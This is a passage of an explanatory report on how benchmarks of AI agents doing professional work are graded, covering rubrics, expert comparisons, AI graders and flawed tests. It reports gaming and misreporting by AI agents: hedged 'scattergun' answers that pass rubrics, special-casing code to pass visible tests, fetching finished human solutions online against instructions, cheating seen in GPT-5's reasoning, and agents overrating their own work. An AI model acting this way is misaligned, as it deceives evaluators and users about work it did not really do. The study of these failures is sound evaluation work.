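Experts wrote a rubric of one to ten true-or-false criteria for each task. An AI model checks the answer against each criterion, and the agent passes only if its answer meets all of them. The Kenvue task would need only one criterion, which would give the correct ratio.

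This approach solves the problem of the missing answer key by selecting work with a checkable result. The rubric can be used to confirm that a banker's valuation is right, but it covers less of what makes a presentation persuasive or a legal memo easy to use. Of the 480 tasks, 422 required only a written reply, and the other 58 required the agent to create or edit a file. The best agents scored about five to seven percentage points lower on the file tasks.

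When the benchmark appeared in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the top score, passing 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt. It met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task, so many of the attempts that failed were partly right. Given eight attempts at each task, it passed 36.7% of tasks at least once and 13.4% all eight times. If it had had the same 24% chance on every task, it would have passed about 89% at least once and almost none all eight times. The model could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all, as with METR's tasks.

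These low scores partly reflect how Mercor made the tasks. Writers could revise a task after testing it on leading models, so the tasks were chosen to be hard for the AI of late 2025. Brand and Burnham could not tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

### How hedged answers inflated the scores

Mercor later reported a top score of 49.6%, for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In July 2026, the company found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers at once, because the rubrics checked only whether the right answer was present. On the Kenvue task, a reply such as "32.00, or 24.00 at the market price" could have passed, although a banker would still have to work out which figure to use.

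*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scattergunning". The revised benchmark, released in September, has 240 tasks, each checked to ensure it has one correct answer. Its new AI judge gives no credit for a criterion if the agent hedges, and the instructions warn agents about this.

Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version at 68.6%. By late November, according to Mercor, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2% and Fable 5.2 80.1%, each with a margin of error of more than four points. Part of the rise from 24% in January came from the revision, which made the tasks clearer and raised scores overall. But the top score's gain of nearly 16 points between September and November came on the revised benchmark.

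Consistency was still a weakness in September. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. A banker who ran it four times on any of the other tasks would have received at least one wrong or incomplete answer.

### What a single brief leaves out

All three benchmarks give the agent one fixed brief and grade what it returns. The standard prompt for the Remote Labor Index includes the instruction "Do not ask any questions", and agents in APEX-Agents may not ask for clarification either. A freelancer working on the ring project might have asked how the client wanted the prongs to look, or sent a sketch before building the model. After seeing Fable 5's ring, the client might have asked for more work on the prongs and received an acceptable version an hour later.

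Leaving out revisions makes sense in a test of autonomous performance, but the ban on questions is harder to justify, since professionals routinely ask clients questions. Complete briefs compensate for the ban, but they also remove a difficult part of the job, noticing what the client has forgotten to mention. Scores could therefore rise or fall if agents received vaguer briefs and could ask about them.

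These evaluations also leave out most organisational context. GDPval excludes tasks that rely on extensive unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires a team. Brand and Burnham point out that even the messier APEX-Agents tasks are separate from a company's wider policies and strategy.

APEX-Agents 1.1 does test a small part of this context. For example, an investment bank might have a convention about whether to use the mean or the median in a calculation, which a new analyst would find by looking through old emails and documents. Mercor now puts such conventions in the world's messages and files, and tells agents that they may be there.

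Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15% of theirs. In Bennett and colleagues' task-level comparison, Kimi K3's success rate was 29.7 percentage points higher when it searched. Some of its failures therefore seem to have come from not looking for information it could have used.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on these benchmarks would not show that AI could take over whole professions. They expect professionals to do less of the work by hand and to spend more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do.

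### Scaffolds, time and money

A low score can also result from the conditions of the test. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour by default, even for projects that had taken a freelancer several days. Brand and Burnham note that the computers had little of the relevant software installed. They ran Linux, so agents could not use Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360 and had to use less capable alternatives. Another scaffold pushed agents towards Veo 3, a Google video generator that often garbles written text, so a model that planned an advertisement well could still fail because the text in the video was garbled.

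The Center for AI Safety has since made the conditions much more generous. Agents now have up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if they need one, and more than 30 professional applications they can operate by mouse and keyboard. A second AI agent reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for improvement. The Center added this critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. The critic counts as part of the system rather than as human help, since no person takes part.

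These changes make it hard to tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models, but they probably account for much of it. The evidence is indirect, since a direct test would run the old models in the new scaffold. Opus 4.5 already had the longer time limit and extra software but completed only nine projects. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same additions, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more to run.

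Brand and Burnham also suspected that the scaffold in APEX-Agents limited models' performance. It offered dozens of specialised tools for jobs such as editing a document's footer. Many of these tools were new versions of software that models could already use. Brand and Burnham predicted that agents would do better with a scaffold designed for programming.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at Microsoft. The study ran the 480 original tasks with the same models and basic instructions, changing only the tools. Opus 4.8 passed 24.2% of tasks with the specialised tools and 30.0% with only a shell, a command line from which it could run its own programs. GPT-5.5 rose from 23.3% to 28.3%. Both models also processed far less text with the shell, so they cost less to run.

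The prediction was right, though the gain was modest. On a second benchmark, set in a simulated software company, the shell raised Opus 4.8's pass rate much more, from 24.1% to 50.6%. Mak and colleagues suggest that a shell helps more with programming and moving between applications than with professional reasoning. Because the gain varies by benchmark, an evaluator cannot correct for a poor scaffold by adding a fixed number of points.

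A better prompt alone can improve a model's work. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and inspect every page before submitting them. The share of runs in which it looked at its own work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Serious formatting errors remained in 64% of its PowerPoint files, down from 86%.

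A poor score in a weak scaffold is therefore little evidence that a model cannot do the work. But a good score achieved with a 24-hour limit and a large budget may overstate the results an ordinary customer would get. Fable 5's limit of $150 per project is not far below the median freelancer cost of $200. At a success rate of 15.8%, it takes about six projects to get one acceptable result. If each project used its whole budget, that result would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. Most projects finish below the limit, so the actual cost is lower, but someone would still have to examine all six deliverables to find the good one.

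## Do graders agree, and can rubrics or AI graders replace them?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both rely on people to judge the work, and people often disagree about the same work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts grading the same GDPval deliverable agreed 70.8% of the time. OpenAI also trained an AI grader to compare deliverables, and it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

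In both figures, a comparison counts as half an agreement when only one grader declares a tie. A verdict is scored 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is one minus the difference between the two scores. Suppose two supervisors compare four pairs of insurance reports. They give the same verdict on two pairs. On the third, one declares a tie and the other prefers the model's report, and on the fourth they prefer different reports. Their agreement is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. Tossing a coin would score 50% on average against any expert, so 71% is only 21 points above chance.

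### How disagreement changes a score

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that nobody declares a tie, and that each grader finds the right answer with the same probability *q*, whatever the other grader does. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If agreement is 71%, *q* is about 82%. Each grader is then wrong in about 18% of comparisons.

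These errors pull scores towards 50%. Take a model whose work really is better than the professional's on 80 tasks out of 100. Graders recognise about 66 of those 80 wins and mistakenly give the model between three and four of the other 20, so it scores about 69%. For a true win rate *w*,

measured win rate = 0.5 + (2*q* − 1)(*w* − 0.5).

When *q* is 82%, a model's measured win rate is about a third closer to 50% than its true win rate. A model with a true win rate of 20% scores about 31%, and one whose work is always better scores only 82%. Collecting more verdicts makes the average steadier but does not remove this effect. Taking the majority verdict of three graders reduces it, because the majority is right about 92% of the time. A model with a true win rate of 80% then scores about 75%.

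The top GDPval score that Patwardhan and colleagues reported in 2026 was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%. Counting each tie as half a win lowers it to 67%, and reversing the formula then gives a true rate of about 76%. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's AI grader is right about 74% of the time and would score the model with a true rate of 80% at about 65%.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Graders' errors are probably not independent. If attractive formatting impresses both supervisors, they will agree on the wrong report, and each will be right less than 82% of the time. There may also be no right answer. If one supervisor wants a short report and the other wants a complete one, neither is mistaken, and there is no true win rate to estimate.

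Patwardhan and colleagues also found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. The low win rate alone explains part of this agreement. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who each picked GPT-4o's work at random one time in eight, and the professional's otherwise, would agree 78% of the time without looking at the work. The average agreement of 71% therefore cannot be used to correct every model's score.

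One result suggests that the average agreement rate is about right for GPT-5, which lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If graders disagree 29% of the time, and equally often in each direction, a second grader should reverse about 24% of those losses. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they reversed about 23%. This result cannot show which grader was right when two disagreed.

### Rubrics and comparisons on the same legal work

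A rubric might reduce disagreement by replacing one broad question with many narrow ones. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a set of legal assignments with expert-written rubrics compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company. The assignments included redrafting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for a first interview with a defendant.

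To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers needed documents whose quality had been ranked independently of both. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", with instructions that varied the depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance of the work. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience judged that the differences resembled those in the work of junior lawyers.

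The study recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years of experience. Each lawyer scored all three versions with the rubric on one task, then compared the three versions in pairs on the next. The group used both methods on the same 30 tasks, but no lawyer used both on one task.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favoured the higher-quality version | 66.9% | 54.2% |
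| Average correlation between the pooled ranking and the intended one | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A correlation of 1 means the ranking matched the intended order exactly, and 0 means no relationship. A single comparison was right only two-thirds of the time, but each task had about 17 for each pair of levels, so most of the errors cancelled out. Errors in the rubric scores did not cancel in the same way. Yang and colleagues found that versions of different quality received the same mark on individual criteria about three-quarters of the time.

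The lawyers' comparisons were not very consistent either. A lawyer's choice of quality level matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, although the lawyers usually saw different documents written to the same instructions.

Much of the advantage of comparisons may come from length, because the better versions were usually longer. The researchers regenerated some of the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and asked lawyers to compare 300 such pairs. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Without that effect, lawyers would have favoured the better version about 56% of the time, close to the rubric's 54%. The lawyers were not necessarily biased, since a legal memo that covers more exceptions has to be longer. Length may also have helped the rubric scores, which the study did not correct in the same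 way.

Yang and colleagues conclude that comparisons are promising for similar legal evaluations, but they do not recommend abandoning rubrics. A rubric can show that a memo lost points for missing a filing deadline, while a comparison shows only that the grader preferred the other memo. The rubrics may have performed poorly because they rewarded different qualities from those the researchers varied. The study is good evidence that these rubrics were poor at ranking fluent documents of similar quality. It is weaker evidence about work that contains serious mistakes, since the researchers did not plant any.

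### How an AI grader applies a rubric

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, studied AI graders on reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Experts wrote between 15 and 60 criteria for each task. In one finance task, a bank wants a memo on how an international vaccine fund raised money on the capital markets. One criterion is that the memo says a breach of the fund's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating.

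The AI grader receives the report and one criterion at a time, and answers yes or no. It does not receive the original brief, because each criterion is meant to make sense without it. Each "yes" earns from one point for an additional detail to four points for a critical one. The report's score is the share of available points it earns.

Experts agreed almost completely on these narrow questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 when two more experts re-marked 1,127 of the answers. AI graders did less well. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts that weights met and unmet criteria equally.

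An AI grader that misjudges individual criteria can still estimate a total score well, because the points it wrongly awards and wrongly withholds partly cancel. The grader that Wang and colleagues chose came within 1.3 percentage points of the experts' overall score for each of three models. A developer comparing average scores could accept that error, but a client who needs to know whether a particular memo got the credit rating right could not rely on the grader, because it may be wrong on that criterion.

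### One rubric or many small questions

ProfBench asks about one criterion at a time, but splitting up the marking does not always help. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study by the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using an AI grader:

- give it the whole rubric in a single prompt;
- have an AI model rewrite the rubric in more detail first;
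- ask about each required item separately and add up the results;
- have an AI model break the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria;
- use software to adjust the prompt automatically, based on artificial examples.

The researchers tested these methods on school essays, answers about biology, records of agents ordering DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. For each, they measured how far the AI's marks were from experts' marks, adjusting for the length of the marking scale.

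The single prompt did best overall. On the responses to harmful requests, it reduced the error by 21 to 25 percentage points compared with an older model built for grading. Breaking the rubric into subcriteria reduced the error by 11 to 17 points with four of the five models tested, and rewriting the rubric increased it with all five. Dev and colleagues suggest that the extra detail added noise and that the automatic adjustments fit the artificial examples too closely. Asking about items separately sometimes helped smaller models, but the differences were within the margin of error.

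These results do not contradict ProfBench. An AI model wrote RAND's subcriteria, while experts wrote ProfBench's to be marked separately. ProfBench did not test putting the whole rubric in one prompt, so it is unclear which approach works better for professional reports. RAND used models such as GPT-4.1 that do not reason at length before answering, and newer models may handle long rubrics differently.

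Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no expertise in the subject. Its error was 3 percentage points lower on essays, and it did about equally well on biology, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Only three people graded each subject. The comparison is a reason to use AI graders instead of untrained workers, but it doesn't show that they can replace an experienced lawyer or banker.

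### Biases and remedies

AI graders, like people, can favour an answer for reasons that have little to do with quality, such as its greater length or its position. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, found in a pilot that the item that experts preferred nearly always came first. A grader that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6%. Evaluators can prevent this by randomising the order, or by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

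AI graders may also favour work by their own model or related models. OpenAI's GDPval grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often on work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' known tendency to favour their own answers. But strong work is also harder to grade, so it is unclear how much of the lower agreement is due to favouritism.

ProfBench measures favouritism more directly, by comparing an AI grader's marks with the experts' marks for each of three models. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 marked OpenAI's o3 about as the experts did, but marked Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 five to six percentage points lower than the experts did. The gap between the most and least favoured models was 5.1 points with minimal reasoning, 1.2 with medium reasoning and 2.3 at the highest setting. A grader can also be biased against a model from its own developer.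 GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, marked o3 14.5 points lower than the experts did, but marked the other two almost as the experts did.

Wang and colleagues therefore chose a grader for low bias as well as accuracy. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and set it to reason more about physics, chemistry and questions of style than about everything else. The gap between models fell to half a point, and the grader matched the best commercial model overall at less than a fiftieth of the cost. They picked these settings after seeing the results on the same data, so the grader may do slightly worse on new reports.

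Bias can also enter through the rubric. In another benchmark that Wang and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers. It then received more than 97% of the available marks, far ahead of every other model.

Any remaining bias matters more if developers train models to score well with AI graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to recheck AI graders against people whenever a new model appears.

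### Judging research proposals

Research plans are especially hard to grade, because nobody knows at the time of grading which plan would lead to the better result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

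The estimate of human performance used scores from two other researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. For each proposal, one of those two scores was picked at random. The higher-scoring proposal matched the correct answer 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 did best among the AI models, scoring 60%, but it scored only 48% with little reasoning. Most of the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Those two were among the leading models on general tests of agents, so general ability does not seem to carry over to this kind of judgement. Because the benchmark has so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. This is precise enough to show that models trail people, but not to rank most of the models.

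Models struggled partly because they gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models were given the same instructions, but when both proposals answered the same question, they often based their choice on it anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, the model was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

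The 77% agreement between researchers covers only pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the better proposal seemed clear. Across all pairs, researchers agreed on 53% before discussion, hardly more than chance, and 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, and requiring a gap of two points raised it further. On an ordinary pair, an AI model that disagreed with one researcher might well agree with another.

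### Cost and consistency

Experts have to make new comparisons for each model tested, whereas a rubric takes most of their time at the start. GDPval's nine comparisons take experts more than nine hours per task for each model. ProfBench's experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the brief and the criteria and marking three reports, but the chosen AI grader could then mark half the benchmark for $0.70. If the two kinds of task were otherwise similar, a rubric with an AI grader would take less expert time in total by the second or third model.

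AI graders are also very consistent. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times, its measured accuracy and bias varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points. A consistent grader can still be biased, for example by always preferring longer reports. Consistency helps a developer see whether a new version has improved, but it is much less useful to a client deciding whether to accept the work.

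### Catching a fatal flaw

A rubric that adds up points can give a high score to work that nobody should use. Suppose a price quote is judged on 20 criteria, five at each of ProfBench's four levels of importance, for a total of 50 points. One quote fails a single criterion, because its monitor doesn't meet the required standards. The manager can't send it, but it loses only four points and scores 92%. Another fails only four minor criteria, all about presentation. The manager could send that one, but it loses eight points and scores 84%.

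APEX-Agents avoids this problem by requiring an answer to meet every criterion, which works when each criterion is essential. But if the rubric also covers presentation, a sound report would fail because of one clumsy heading. A sensible compromise is to require all the critical criteria and average the scores on the rest. Deducting points for errors, as BigLaw Bench does, is less dependable. When GPT-5.4 applied those rubrics, its deductions cancelled out the extra points that better documents had earned, and removing the deductions made its rankings much more accurate.

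A rubric also cannot catch a flaw that its writer did not foresee. An expert reading the whole document might catch it, but only with enough time. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study typically took about two minutes per comparison, which is too short to check every citation in a long memo. Even a careful comparison records only which document is better. In GDPval, only the separate review of GPT-5's losing work showed that experts considered about 3% of it catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues did not review the winning work this way.

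AI graders can miss fatal flaws because their instructions are too gentle. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals. Llama 3.3 70B caught only 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. With a harsher prompt it caught 55.6%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals, all of which it had accepted before. This model is old and newer ones may do better, but the trade-off applies to any grader, and reporting only overall agreement hides it.

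Comparisons by experts are therefore a good way to rank systems whose work is already competent, and rubrics with AI graders are a cheap way to track progress and find weaknesses. Neither is enough to show autonomous performance, which requires work that someone could use without correcting it. To show this, experts need to judge whether each deliverable is fit for use, and they need time to check for flaws that would make it unusable. An AI grader could take over part of this checking once evaluators have measured how many of these flaws it misses in the same kind of work.

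## Does work that passes an automatic test meet a professional standard?

Evaluators rely on automatic tests most in software, because a program can run the finished code and check what it does. This method, called algorithmic scoring, is fast, cheap and easy to repeat. In holistic scoring, evaluators judge whether the whole deliverable is fit for use, as they do in the Remote Labor Index. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, already apply a holistic standard. Their maintainers review each proposed change, known as a pull request or PR, and decide whether to merge it into the project.

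Maintainers often refuse code that works. Suppose a programmer adds a bulk discount to the equipment manufacturer's quoting software, and it prices every test order correctly, but the programmer copied the price calculation into a new file instead of reusing the existing code. A careful maintainer would send the change back, because anyone who later changes how prices work will have to do so in both places and will sooner or later forget one.

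### Working code that still needed repair

METR's *Research Update* (2025) scored the same agent's work by automatic tests and by human review. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects and had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and could not see the tests the developers had written for their own versions. It passed those tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

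Only four of the 15 reviewed changes had passed the tests. The table shows how many changes had each fault.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 8 | 3 |
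| Other problems with code quality | 7 | 2 |

One of the four added a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, which can consist of several characters. The function did the same job as the human's version, but the code was longer than necessary, checked its inputs needlessly and did not use a counting function that the project already had. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

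The four changes that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time the tasks had taken people. The average for all 15 changes was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. By these estimates, which METR calls very rough, the changes that passed took roughly half as long to repair as those that failed.

With so few changes reviewed, the true share of mergeable work could have been as high as one in five. The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict rules, while a small firm's internal tool might need much less documentation.

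### Asking the maintainers

METR's staff did not maintain the projects whose code they judged, but for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each task, the agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the human fix, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeds. 265 of the changes had passed these tests.

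Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, without telling the maintainers which were which. They accepted 68% of the human changes. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. Because the 68% comes from 47 changes, the true figure could be from about 54% to 80%, and that model's score from about 43% to 63%.

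Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor code quality, some for breaking other parts of the project and some for failing to solve the problem at all. METR got a similar result when it also counted changes that the maintainers thought were more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR made the study more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four passing changes in its earlier study. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to, which made the study harsher on them. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

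It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Across all five models, merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark at its release.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's criteria

Asking maintainers to read every change by every new model would be slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that records their judgement in advance. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write tasks based on their own projects, along with the criteria a change must meet for them to merge it. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

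Software then applies the criteria. Some are ordinary tests of whether the code works, and others limit which files the agent may change or how many lines it may add. The software also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on faulty code cannot detect the fault. An AI grader assesses qualities such as readability. If a valid solution differs from the original only in the names it uses, an AI model adapts the tests to fit it.

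A blocker is a criterion that a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change earns the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. This prevents cases like a quote scoring 92% despite offering the wrong monitor.

One task asks for a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there, so the maintainer had decided that code with this flaw could not be accepted.

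Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps this method but uses larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both.

Models that had looked similar scored further apart under the stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on the new one, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

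Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is the share of its changes that clear every blocker, multiplied by the average mark those changes receive, so it is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. Since no mark can exceed 100%, at least 49.1% of the changes cleared the blockers. If those changes averaged 80% of the available points, then about 61% of all the changes cleared the blockers.

The maintainers also never saw Fable 5.2's changes, so they could not catch a flaw that their criteria had missed. Lu and colleagues looked for such gaps and report an 81% reduction in grading errors compared with other benchmarks. However, they describe this figure in one part of their announcement as a reduction in wrongly accepted changes and in another as a reduction in all errors, so it is hard to know how much the grading improved.

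### When valid work fails

Automatic tests can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test problems were responsible for the slow improvement.

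OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

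The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it had chosen because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If none of those could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

METR's maintainers had found much less evidence of this error. They reviewed failed changes on 27 problems and found valid work on only one. The two results are compatible, partly because 27 problems is a small sample and the true rate could be nearly one in five. OpenAI had also selected problems likely to be flawed. A badly written test can also fail a change that a maintainer would have rejected anyway, for instance because the code was hard to read.

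OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct guess that the setting had been added in a later version of the software.

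OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and the human fix when given only the problem's identification code. Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

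OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

By then, the best model was passing 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% were sound, the broken tasks it passed must have made up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of these passes may have come from weak tests that accepted incomplete work, the issue human reviewers named most often in 9.4% of tasks. In other cases, the model may have remembered the solution or guessed what the tests required.

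### Passing the test without doing the job

An agent can also pass a test through reward hacking, without doing the job. Suppose a test checks that an order for forty monitors totals $36,000. An agent that can see the test could write code that returns 36,000 whenever the quantity is forty. The code would pass, but it would give the wrong total for forty monitors of a differently priced model. Agents that gave hedged answers on APEX-Agents exploited a similar gap in the rubrics.

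Hiding the tests makes this kind of special-casing very difficult, but an agent may still find the answer elsewhere. In METR's 2025 study, the agent had internet access and was told not to look at code newer than the version it was given, but in several runs it found the human's finished change online. METR excluded those runs, then checked every other run on the same tasks by hand and found a few more. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a similar rule for that version of the benchmark, which gives a score of zero to any run flagged for unfair internet use.

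Evaluators can also look for ways to cheat a test before giving it to a model. Lu and colleagues had each task's author play a lazy or hostile programmer and try to pass with wrong or incomplete work. They also asked Devin to look for other ways to cheat. The author then wrote a correct solution that differed from the original, to check that the criteria accepted it. Both tests matter because a stricter check catches more cheating but may also fail more valid work.

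Evaluators can also read what the model writes while it works. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Such a review can miss cheating that the model does not mention, so evaluators still need to inspect the finished code and the record of its actions.

### What a pass leaves for a person to do

If the tests are sound and the agent has neither cheated nor seen the answer, a pass is good evidence that it can produce code that behaves as the tests require. For a script that will be used once to convert a file, this may be all the professional standard requires, and the agent's performance could count as autonomous. Code that other people will build on has to meet further requirements. Most time horizons are based on automatic scoring, so they are better evidence of the length of task an agent can get working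 than of the length it can finish to a maintainer's satisfaction.

After an agent's change passes an automatic test, someone still has to read it, decide whether it fits the project and repair it if it doesn't. Developers can hand some of this work back to the agent. The agent's performance is limited if a maintainer has to point out that the documentation is missing, but it can still count as autonomous if a program in the scaffold sends the same message.

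Formatting errors and missing documentation suit this approach because a program or an AI grader can look for them in almost any project. Design faults are harder to catch automatically. In the task about warnings, nobody could write a check for the fault until the maintainer realised that someone might redirect the messages.

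## Can levels be compared across different kinds of work?

In February 2026, the highest scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham compare the three because they all test professional work done on a computer. Someone who saw only the GDPval score might think that AI was close to matching professionals, while someone who saw only the Remote Labor Index score might think that it could do almost none of their work.

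GPT-5.2 Pro led on GDPval, and Claude Opus 4.6 led on the other two benchmarks. The difference between models explains little of the spread in scores, because one model's scores can vary just as widely. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, scored 84.5% on GDPval's public tasks according to Mercor, but only 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index. In Mak and colleagues' comparison of tools, it passed between 24% and 30% of the original APEX-Agents tasks.

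| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| More recent score | 88.3% | 82.4% | 15.8% |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | A written reply | 3D models, video, images and audio |
| What counts as success | A grader does not prefer the professional's work | The answer meets every criterion | A client would accept the work, and it is as good as the freelancer's |
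| Grader in February | Experts in the occupation | An AI model with a rubric | Trained evaluators |

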